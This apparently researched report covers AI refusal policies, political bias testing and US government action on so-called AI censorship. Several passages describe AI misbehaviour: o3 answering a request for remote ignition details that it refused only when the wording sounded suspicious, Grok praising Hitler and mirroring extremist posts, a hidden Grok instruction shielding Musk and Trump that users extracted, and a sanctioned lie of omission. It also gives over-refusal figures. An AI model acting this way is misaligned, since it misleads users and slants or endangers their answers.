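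OpenAI's rules on contested subjects hardly changed. Its model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This restriction has become more important because OpenAI also wants the model to use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. Without the restriction, a chatbot that remembered a user's church or trade union might start slanting its answers toward that user's existing politics, and few users would complain of bias.

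Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and considered the two versions similar in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Political questions often have no obvious answer.

The published rules partly answer Wang and Göksel's complaint that safety training is opaque. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, rather than AI that a few control. But OpenAI still writes the Spec, so Wang and Göksel's complaint about concentrated power remains.

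### Rewarding a partial answer

OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Under the older method, the model learned to comply fully with requests it judged acceptable and refuse the rest. This works badly for "dual-use" questions, whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a user asking for the exact electrical set-up needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained with the older method, treated this as an engineering problem and answered in full. When the researchers reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused in one sentence, even though both versions asked for the same information. A criminal could therefore get the details by wording the question carefully, while a fireworks hobbyist could be refused for wording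 it clumsily.

OpenAI introduced its new method, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, and it has two stages:

1. The model learns from example answers that another model wrote after consulting the relevant safety policy. It learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a brief reason and a safer alternative.
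2. The model then writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores each one twice. The safety score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is *h* × *s*.

Suppose the model generates three answers to the fireworks question, with scores invented for illustration. A full set of specifications is very helpful but clearly unsafe, so it earns 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures but explains which safety standards apply and what to ask the manufacturer might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training makes answers like the third more likely.

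GPT-5 replied this way to the innocent-sounding version. Its reply was stricter than o3's reply to the same wording but more useful than o3's refusal of the suspicious version, so the new method is not simply looser.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those two models differ in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model graded the answers. Of the two matched models, the one trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

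People outside OpenAI then judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without seeing the company's policy. The first four rows of the table show their results. The last row comes from a separate test in which an AI model graded answers to 620 prompts related to biological weapons.

| Measure | Older method | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe, matched models | 87% | 90% |
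| Judged the more helpful answer, matched models | 30% | 53% |
| Answers judged safe, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high harm, o3 and GPT-5 | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The human ratings make the results more convincing than OpenAI's automated grades alone. One of the largest automated gains is less impressive than it looks. On malicious prompts, the matched model improved by more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale, but that scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice. A person who wanted the forbidden answer may not find that advice helpful. The prompts covered crime, sex, hate speech and private data, so the experiment didn't measure refusals of political requests.

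A partial answer can also hide a restriction that a refusal would reveal. GPT-5 told the user what it was leaving out of the fireworks answer, but OpenAI allows an exception for dangerous secrets. If someone tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon by asking about it indirectly, the model should answer as if it didn't know. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. Musk's objection that companies train AI to lie is weak against ordinary refusals. It does apply here, though most people would probably accept this lie.

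Others besides OpenAI have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on a related technique, describes a growing line of research on explanations and safer alternatives. It says this research began because training focused on refusals can be shallow and brittle. Yuan and colleagues see a similar approach in Anthropic's February 2025 account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The tone of refusals also changed. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals of harmful requests, compared with 0–4% for models from early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92%. People who resent being lectured by a chatbot may well prefer GPT-4o's brief apologies. On average, 39% of refusals included some alternative help.

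### Companies that grade their own bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's, from October, used about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 subjects. The versions ranged from emotionally charged conservative to emotionally charged liberal. An AI model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

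By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics.

Anthropic's test, published in November, comes closer to measuring what National Review complained about. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 subjects. Each pair set the same task from opposing political positions, such as one essay in favour of a policy and another against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the two answers, checking whether the tested model had put equal effort into both, acknowledged opposing views or refused.

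Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. These differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The two Claude models refused 3–5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. Anthropic repeated some of the grading with GPT-5 and got broadly similar results, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. But the two graders could still share a bias. If both models learned from similar text to treat a mildly left-wing framing as neutral, both would pass answers that a conservative reader would find slanted.

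The company also chooses the questions. Anthropic's test was about American politics, so it couldn't have revealed the reluctance to criticise repressive governments that the Oversight Board later found in a Claude model. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat or change the test. A company that trains its models to score well on its own test will tend to improve the score faster than it reduces the bias.

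### Meta and xAI

Meta was more direct about its aim. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects, and it blamed the training data available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such subjects, down from 7% for its previous model. It also said Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did. Anthropic later tested six models and found that Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. The two companies used different questions, so both figures could be correct, which is a good reason not to rely on a single company's number.

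Meta also responded to a lawsuit from Robby Starbuck, the activist who is now suing Google. He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the January 6 attack on the Capitol. That August, Meta settled and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. This is the clearest example of a political critic gaining influence over a company's models.

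Musk had promised a chatbot that would put truth above political correctness. xAI adjusts Grok's behaviour partly through the system prompt, and in 2025 its instructions caused three public failures:

- In February, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The company removed the line and blamed an employee.
- In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started to publish its prompts.
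- In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

The February instruction was political censorship by the standard Musk applied to his competitors, since it hid criticism of a president and of the company's owner. The instruction was a single line of text, which users found only by getting Grok to reveal it.

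Only the July failure followed a loosening of the rules. In its apology, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, in use for 16 hours, under which Grok was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and was to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok imitated them. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a model doesn't start praising Hitler merely because it refuses less. In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 itself argued for both sides of American disputes without anything similar happening. But permission to offend, combined with an instruction to match the tone of posts, even angry ones, removed much of the restraint Grok had learned in training.

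### Protection against severe harm

OpenAI separated refusals on political subjects from refusals to help with severe harm, so reducing the first need not mean more help for terrorists. It made openness on controversial subjects a default that others can adjust, but kept the prohibitions on severe harm at the root level, where others can't override them. In OpenAI's test with biological prompts, GPT-5 gave safer and more helpful answers than o3.

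There is less independent evidence. Li and colleagues tested a set of models, several of them from 2026, and found that they refused 77% of harmful requests on average. The rate was 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice, which includes medical and legal questions. Models can evidently refuse some subjects far more often than others. But the study didn't test political requests separately, and it can't show whether a company's protections weakened as its political refusals declined.

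xAI is the most worrying case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for this. The report that it published in August described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. So even the company most hostile to "woke AI" accepted that some refusals were necessary. Its lateness may reflect haste and a small safety team more than any trade-off between free speech and safety.

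Some of OpenAI's changes in October 2026 could affect severe risks but have little to do with politics. Mowshowitz points out that the root rules now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and legal violations. Users can also now override the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions, because OpenAI moved that rule from the root level to the user level. He regrets both changes, though the second may make little practical difference.

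### How much of this was politics?

ICAI links the February 2025 Spec to a wider shift among technology companies after Trump returned to office. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI denied it. The company told TechCrunch that it had long believed in giving users more control.

OpenAI's record partly supports this. In early 2023, Altman promised more neutral defaults and more user control. In the May 2024 Spec, the company said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexually explicit content in suitable settings, which users, not Republican politicians, had demanded. OpenAI also credited outside feedback and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, though it admitted that they did not yet reflect broad public views.

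User complaints can't explain all of the changes, however. Many of the earliest protests were about sex and fiction, yet in October 2025 OpenAI's policies still prohibited explicit erotica, while its models were supposed to make the case for Stalin on request. Loosening the rules on political content first is what one would expect if OpenAI gave more weight to politicians' complaints than to those of people writing erotic stories. It doesn't prove political motives, though, because sexual content carries legal and commercial risks that political essays mostly don't.

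The published bias scores are easier to attribute to politics. Both appeared within four months of a federal purchasing rule against ideological bias in AI, and a score is convenient to show a government customer. Anthropic had been training Claude to be balanced on political subjects since early 2024, so the rule can't have created that aim, but it gave the company a reason to publicize the results. Safe-completions are the least political of the changes. They fixed a fault that let dangerous requests through and blocked harmless ones, which OpenAI would have had good reason to do under any president.

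## What has the US government done to end what it calls AI censorship?

The strongest measure President Trump and his allies in Congress have taken is a rule about which models federal agencies may buy. They have also demanded documents from companies, renamed the government's AI safety institute, cancelled research grants and asked Congress for legislation. They have not forbidden any company to train its chatbot to refuse requests.

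### The first order and the letters to companies

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which begins by arguing that to keep its lead, the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Like other executive orders, it instructs federal agencies and doesn't directly bind private companies.

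The Economic Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the order told officials to write a plan within 180 days and review what agencies had already done. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump didn't name the existing policies he thought were holding AI back. He also didn't identify one that had put ideology into a model.

In the plan, published on July 23, the White House told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Evidently seeing no contradiction, it also recommended federal investment in understanding how models work inside and in keeping them under control, which is close to alignment research.

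In March 2025, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies asking for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. His subcommittee's report three months earlier had lacked documents of this kind. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia, but not Elon Musk's xAI. The letters were requests, which a company can decline without breaking the law, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called them subpoenas.

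The committee has used subpoenas to investigate a different question, whether foreign officials tried to censor American speech. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) describes letters to ten companies, this time including xAI, reminding them to hand over their communications with "foreign censors" such as the European Commission. The companies had already produced thousands of documents, which may show what European officials wanted but can't show what Biden's officials asked of AI companies.

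### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the most relevant order on the day the plan came out. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that threatens reliable AI. It gives three examples: Gemini's pictures of popes and American founders, a model's refusal to make images celebrating the achievements of white people when it made them for other races, and a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

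The order is part of a campaign that extends well beyond AI. In *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a fact sheet, the White House lists it alongside Trump's actions against DEI in the military, the diplomatic service and air traffic regulation.

Agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
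- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The second principle ends with a large exception. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could therefore sell the government a model with a political judgment built in if it disclosed this. OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec, so it has a head start on complying. The principle does prohibit hidden instructions like the one xAI used in February 2025, which protected Musk and Trump from criticism.

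The order applies to models that agencies buy, and Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. He allowed exceptions for national security systems. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

### From the order to the contracts

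Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, an agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Most large developers already publish the first three.

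For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test is a set of paired political prompts, the method Anthropic had used a month earlier.

The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies don't have to apply it to free open-source models or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. They must apply it to image generators only "where practicable", even though the order's leading example is pictures generated by Gemini.

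Lawyers and critics quickly noted that this was mild. The law firm Crowell & Moring titled its summary *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) objected in the legal magazine Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy sent out its contract clause in May. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter than the guidance. A contractor must test for bias, pay to correct any that the government finds, and re-check the model every year. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment. For now, the department has exempted the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, because it found the policy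 hard to apply to research.

Trump's Energy Department also writes contracts that require tests for demographic bias and an assessment of each system's effect on civil rights. These requirements resemble the Biden administration's requests for less biased models, which Jordan's subcommittee had treated as evidence of censorship.

The Pentagon did not issue its guidance on buying AI until October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory, but that each part of the military may adapt the template contract language to the risk of a particular purchase.

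The most public argument was over a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use. Its first draft, the GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare it with the revision that followed in June. The final version took effect on October 19. The demand for neutrality changed from one document to the next:

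| Document | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user requests or can readily discover them |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI named again; no exception for judgments the user can discover |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favour or disfavour to any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
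| GSA draft, June 2026 | No intentional partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; no ban on partisan judgments |

Under the March draft, a model sold to the government also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its maker's discretionary policies. This term could cover a company's rule against helping with dangerous biology as easily as a rule about political essays. The GSA added that no vendor would have to retrain a model, so the term would mainly have affected filters and system prompts. Letson and colleagues found the same term in the June draft.

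The October clause gives the government the right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so the government, as a customer, evidently wants some of those guardrails in place. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service. The GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and still has to go through formal rulemaking.

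### Why neutrality is hard to put in a contract

The two principles can conflict. If an Energy Department employee asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate, a truthful model will answer yes. But under the department's clause, a default answer must not "disadvantage" any viewpoint, and some people believe humans aren't responsible. Officials will presumably read the clause sensibly, but the contractor has to rely on that because the contract's wording doesn't settle whether the answer is allowed.

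The order avoids part of this problem by banning only intentional bias, but this means it doesn't cover bias that no one planned. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three models moved left during the training that makes them useful as assistants, possibly without anyone intending it. A model with unintended bias would satisfy the order's ban but could fail the Energy Department's test, which is based on behaviour.

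Intent is also hard to judge for companies that resell someone else's model. A contractors' association said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose software lets agencies use other firms' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule completely.

A contract would be easier to enforce if it set a numerical limit on uneven treatment. For example, an agency might test a model on 500 pairs of opposing requests and find uneven treatment in 25 of them. If 13 favour the left and 12 the right, the model is a little erratic. Chance is a poor explanation if 20 favour the left, since an unbiased model would favour the left that heavily only about once in 500 tests. An agency could write a limit like this into a contract today, but someone would still have to make the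 political choices of which pairs to use and what counts as uneven.

None of the government's documents sets such a limit. The GSA's first two drafts let the government run its own tests without showing them to the company. Secrecy has an advantage, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But a company that might lose a contract over a test needs some way to dispute the result. The June draft partly met this need by requiring the government to explain its reasons for ending a contract.

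Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah". She called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of EFF was less relieved. She supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The word "unsolicited" is useful, since people filling in a tax form don't want opinions on immigration. But McSherry thinks different people will apply "ideological" to very different things.

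### The renamed institutes

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed his department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

This was an odd description of the institute, which had no power to limit anyone and relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Its published tests covered biology, hacking, software skills and how easily users could get around safeguards. Its closest work to policing content was on voluntary guidance for labelling and detecting AI-generated pictures, video and text.

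Lutnick kept most of the technical work. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He also gave CAISI two new jobs, examining foreign models for hidden influence and opposing foreign rules that he considers burdensome. In September 2025 it published a study of DeepSeek's models that measured, among other things, how often they repeated misleading claims by the Chinese government. The evaluations the institute published before it was renamed had not tested a model's politics.

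The larger change had come in March, before the institute was renamed. Wired reported that the institute's outside research partners received a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Researchers who study whether AI systems treat groups of people differently lost official support as a result.

Some testing has since expanded. In August 2026, White House officials said the government would review closed models, whose weights companies keep private, for security risks, as Will reports in the article on industry's comments. Jordan's subcommittee had called such inspection censorship, but the administration now evidently regards at least some of it as a security matter.

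Britain had already renamed its own institute in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also set up a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, criticised the loss of work on bias.

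Research on alignment grew at the British institute after the change. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control. This roughly matches what Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Miller wanted in 2022, which was to keep research on catastrophe separate from decisions about offensive content. Stephen Casper objected that work on bias also produces tools for dealing with greater dangers, and his objection still applies.

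### Cancelled research grants

On his first day in office, Trump also signed an order against federal censorship, which forbade officials to use government resources to restrict Americans' lawful speech. The National Science Foundation (NSF) applied the order to research in April 2025, announcing that it would no longer fund research on fighting misinformation if others could use that research to suppress speech. It also began to cancel existing grants on misinformation and on diversity. It ended more than 400 grants at once and well over a thousand by the summer, most of them unrelated to AI.

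That May, The New York Times described some of the cancelled projects. One, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was building a tool to detect AI-generated fake photos and videos. Another, at Kent State University, studied how people posing as ordinary users manipulate social media. The foundation also cancelled research on ways to evade censors in China, which is hard to reconcile with a policy against censorship.

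The NSF claimed the power to end grants that no longer served its priorities. Researchers at the University of California challenged this. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore many of their grants, but other plaintiffs had less success.

None of these widely reported cases was about alignment. The foundation had a programme for alignment research, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it started in 2023 with money from the charity Open Philanthropy and which dealt with neither misinformation nor diversity. With so many cancellations, a less prominent alignment project may also have lost its funding. Studies of fairness in AI, which some people count as alignment research, were at much greater risk. But the known cancellations affected research on what people say online, as Jordan's subcommittee had wanted in 2024.

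### The request to Congress

A president can revoke executive orders and grant policies at any time. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress for more permanent measures in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a four-page set of recommendations required by Executive Order 14365, Trump's order against state AI laws. In the section on "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech", the White House asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also asks Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate what the platform tells people.

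Neither request would help a user whose chatbot refuses to write a poem about Trump. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* points out that the White House treats censorship mainly as government coercion, and that its proposal would protect private developers. This narrow definition of censorship, which Barthold largely uses, is very different from the complaint that made the issue popular.

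The framework has no legal force and contains no draft law. In March, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought Congress was very unlikely to adopt any of it soon, and none of it had become law by July. Harriet Hageman's bill to let people sue officials would fulfil part of the second request.

In a passage on protecting children, the White House also advised Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content". That is good advice, but the GSA had ignored it in the draft clause it released the same month.

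### Buyer or censor?

Critics think the government is now doing what it accused Biden of doing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), EFF and two other groups asked the GSA to drop the neutrality requirement. They argued that when the government leaves a standard undefined and judges compliance itself, it can push developers to change their models to suit whoever is in power. A Democratic administration could use the same clause to decide that a model's views on gender or policing were "ideological". One of the groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, considers the October clause much less open to abuse, though still broad enough for an official to pressure a vendor.

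The administration argues that it is only choosing what to buy. Any customer may refuse a product it considers unreliable, and a public agency has a good reason not to give citizens a chatbot that favours one party. The Supreme Court has given this argument some support. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government decide which speech to pay for in its own programme, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it stopped the government from requiring groups that took its money to adopt its opinions as their own.

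The outcome may therefore depend on which model the condition affects. The GSA's March draft would have tested a system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a company could pass by using a special system prompt for those users, without changing its public chatbot. The order goes further because it concerns how a model is "developed", and companies usually train one model for all their customers. If they retrain it to keep federal business, their other customers get the government's preferred version too. The bias scores OpenAI and Anthropic published suggest that the order may already have had some influence outside government.

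Critics also doubt that officials will apply the rule evenly. In September 2025, two months after Grok had praised Hitler, the GSA agreed to offer it to the federal government for 42 cents per agency. The advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies had already asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government, citing Trump's order. Vought hadn't yet written the guidance, so agencies had no agreed test to apply. Grok 4 would have passed the test that Anthropic published that November more easily than most of its competitors.

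## Which AI laws are attacked as censorship, and which are not?

The federal purchasing rule affects only companies that want government customers. State AI laws apply far more widely, and since December 2025 the Trump administration has accused Colorado of using an AI anti-discrimination law to force models to give false answers. Opponents of frontier safety laws, which address severe harms from the most capable models, have seldom made the same accusation. They mostly complain about cost, lost innovation and different rules in different states.

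### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, such as whether they got a job, a loan, a home, a university place or medical care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to disclose risks and take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

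The legislators were trying to address a real problem, software that discriminates without anyone intending it to. Amazon once scrapped an experimental hiring program after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The program was trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. Nobody at Amazon had told it to prefer men, so a law against deliberate discrimination would not have applied.

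Critics say that preventing such effects means making models less truthful. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another will fail to repay. If the lender rejects everyone above a certain level of risk, it will probably reject more of the second group. If the developer lowers that group's risk scores to even out the rejections, the predictions become less accurate.

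The objection is fair in that case, but it doesn't fit Amazon's program, where correcting the scores would have made them a better guide to who could do the job. It also isn't clear that Colorado required anyone to doctor accurate scores. The law covered only unlawful effects, and under existing civil rights law a business can often defend a practice that serves a legitimate need if no fairer alternative would work as well. The lender could also drop an input, such as the applicant's postcode, or move the cut-off for everyone.

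### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the law would compel the company to change Grok so that its answers on racial justice and other subjects matched the state's opinions. It points to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI says that to obey the law, a developer would have to distinguish between the discrimination Colorado likes and the discrimination it dislikes, and build that distinction into its model.

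The quotation leaves out the words that limited the exemption to systems used only to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. Under the exemption, an employer could have used AI to advertise a job more widely, but not to score applicants by race.

xAI is on firmer ground when it describes how people use Grok. Recruiters screen résumés with it and mortgage brokers process documents with it, so the company expected the law to treat Grok as a "high-risk" system. Civil rights law already limits how an employer may rank applicants, with or without a chatbot. But, as with the federal purchasing rule, a change made for one kind of customer could reach all the others. If xAI retrained Grok to rank résumés more evenly, Grok might also start to answer ordinary questions about race and work differently.

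Another part of Colorado's law was more open to a free speech challenge. It exempted chatbots that only provide information and answer questions, as long as they had a use policy that prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. "Harmful" is a vague term, and the exemption gave companies an incentive to promise to restrict what their chatbots said in order to avoid the law's heavier duties.

Besides its free speech claim, xAI argues that Colorado's law is unconstitutional because it regulates business in other states, is too vague, and denies people equal protection through its diversity exemption. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on equal protection grounds, although its officials spoke of "woke DEI ideology" and models forced to "produce false results". According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the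 first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law.

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On April 27 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case until the state finishes writing rules for the law or any replacement. xAI will then have 28 days to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the state can't penalise violations that occur before the court decides on that request or in the two weeks after.

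### Why Colorado replaced the law

The censorship charge came too late to explain most of the law's troubles. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" in 2024, saying a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Within weeks, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. The legislature postponed it in 2025. A state working group then published a much narrower framework on March 17, 2026, three weeks before xAI sued.

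The lawsuit may have led legislators to act faster. No replacement bill existed when xAI filed its complaint. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and it passed the state senate in six days, a speed that the law firm Proskauer (2026) remarks on. The bill became law on May 14 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the new law requires a business to tell people when it uses software to make, guide or assist an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain in plain language what part the software played. That person can have factual errors in their data corrected, but can't demand a correction to a score or a prediction. These duties seem unlikely to force a model to lie.

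*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) adds that the new law applies existing federal and state civil rights law to AI systems. Companies can still be liable for discrimination, but Colorado no longer has its own definition of discrimination, which included a diversity exemption.

Business groups still object, but on more ordinary legal and practical grounds. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft rules exceed the statute, are unworkable in places and differ needlessly from other rules. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months to comply and a cost estimate. Banks and technology companies made similar requests that October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

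### From the White House to the Federal Trade Commission

Four months before xAI sued, President Trump adopted the argument about false answers as national policy. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, sought to remove state AI laws. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that some were making developers "embed ideological bias" in their models, for which he cited Colorado's law as an example.

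The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that protects consumers from dishonest businesses, 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The commission took more than twice as long. On July 1, 2026, it released the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, on a 2–0 vote, and gave the public until July 31 to comment. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

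1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer possible.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue accuracy and whatever goal they have set it.
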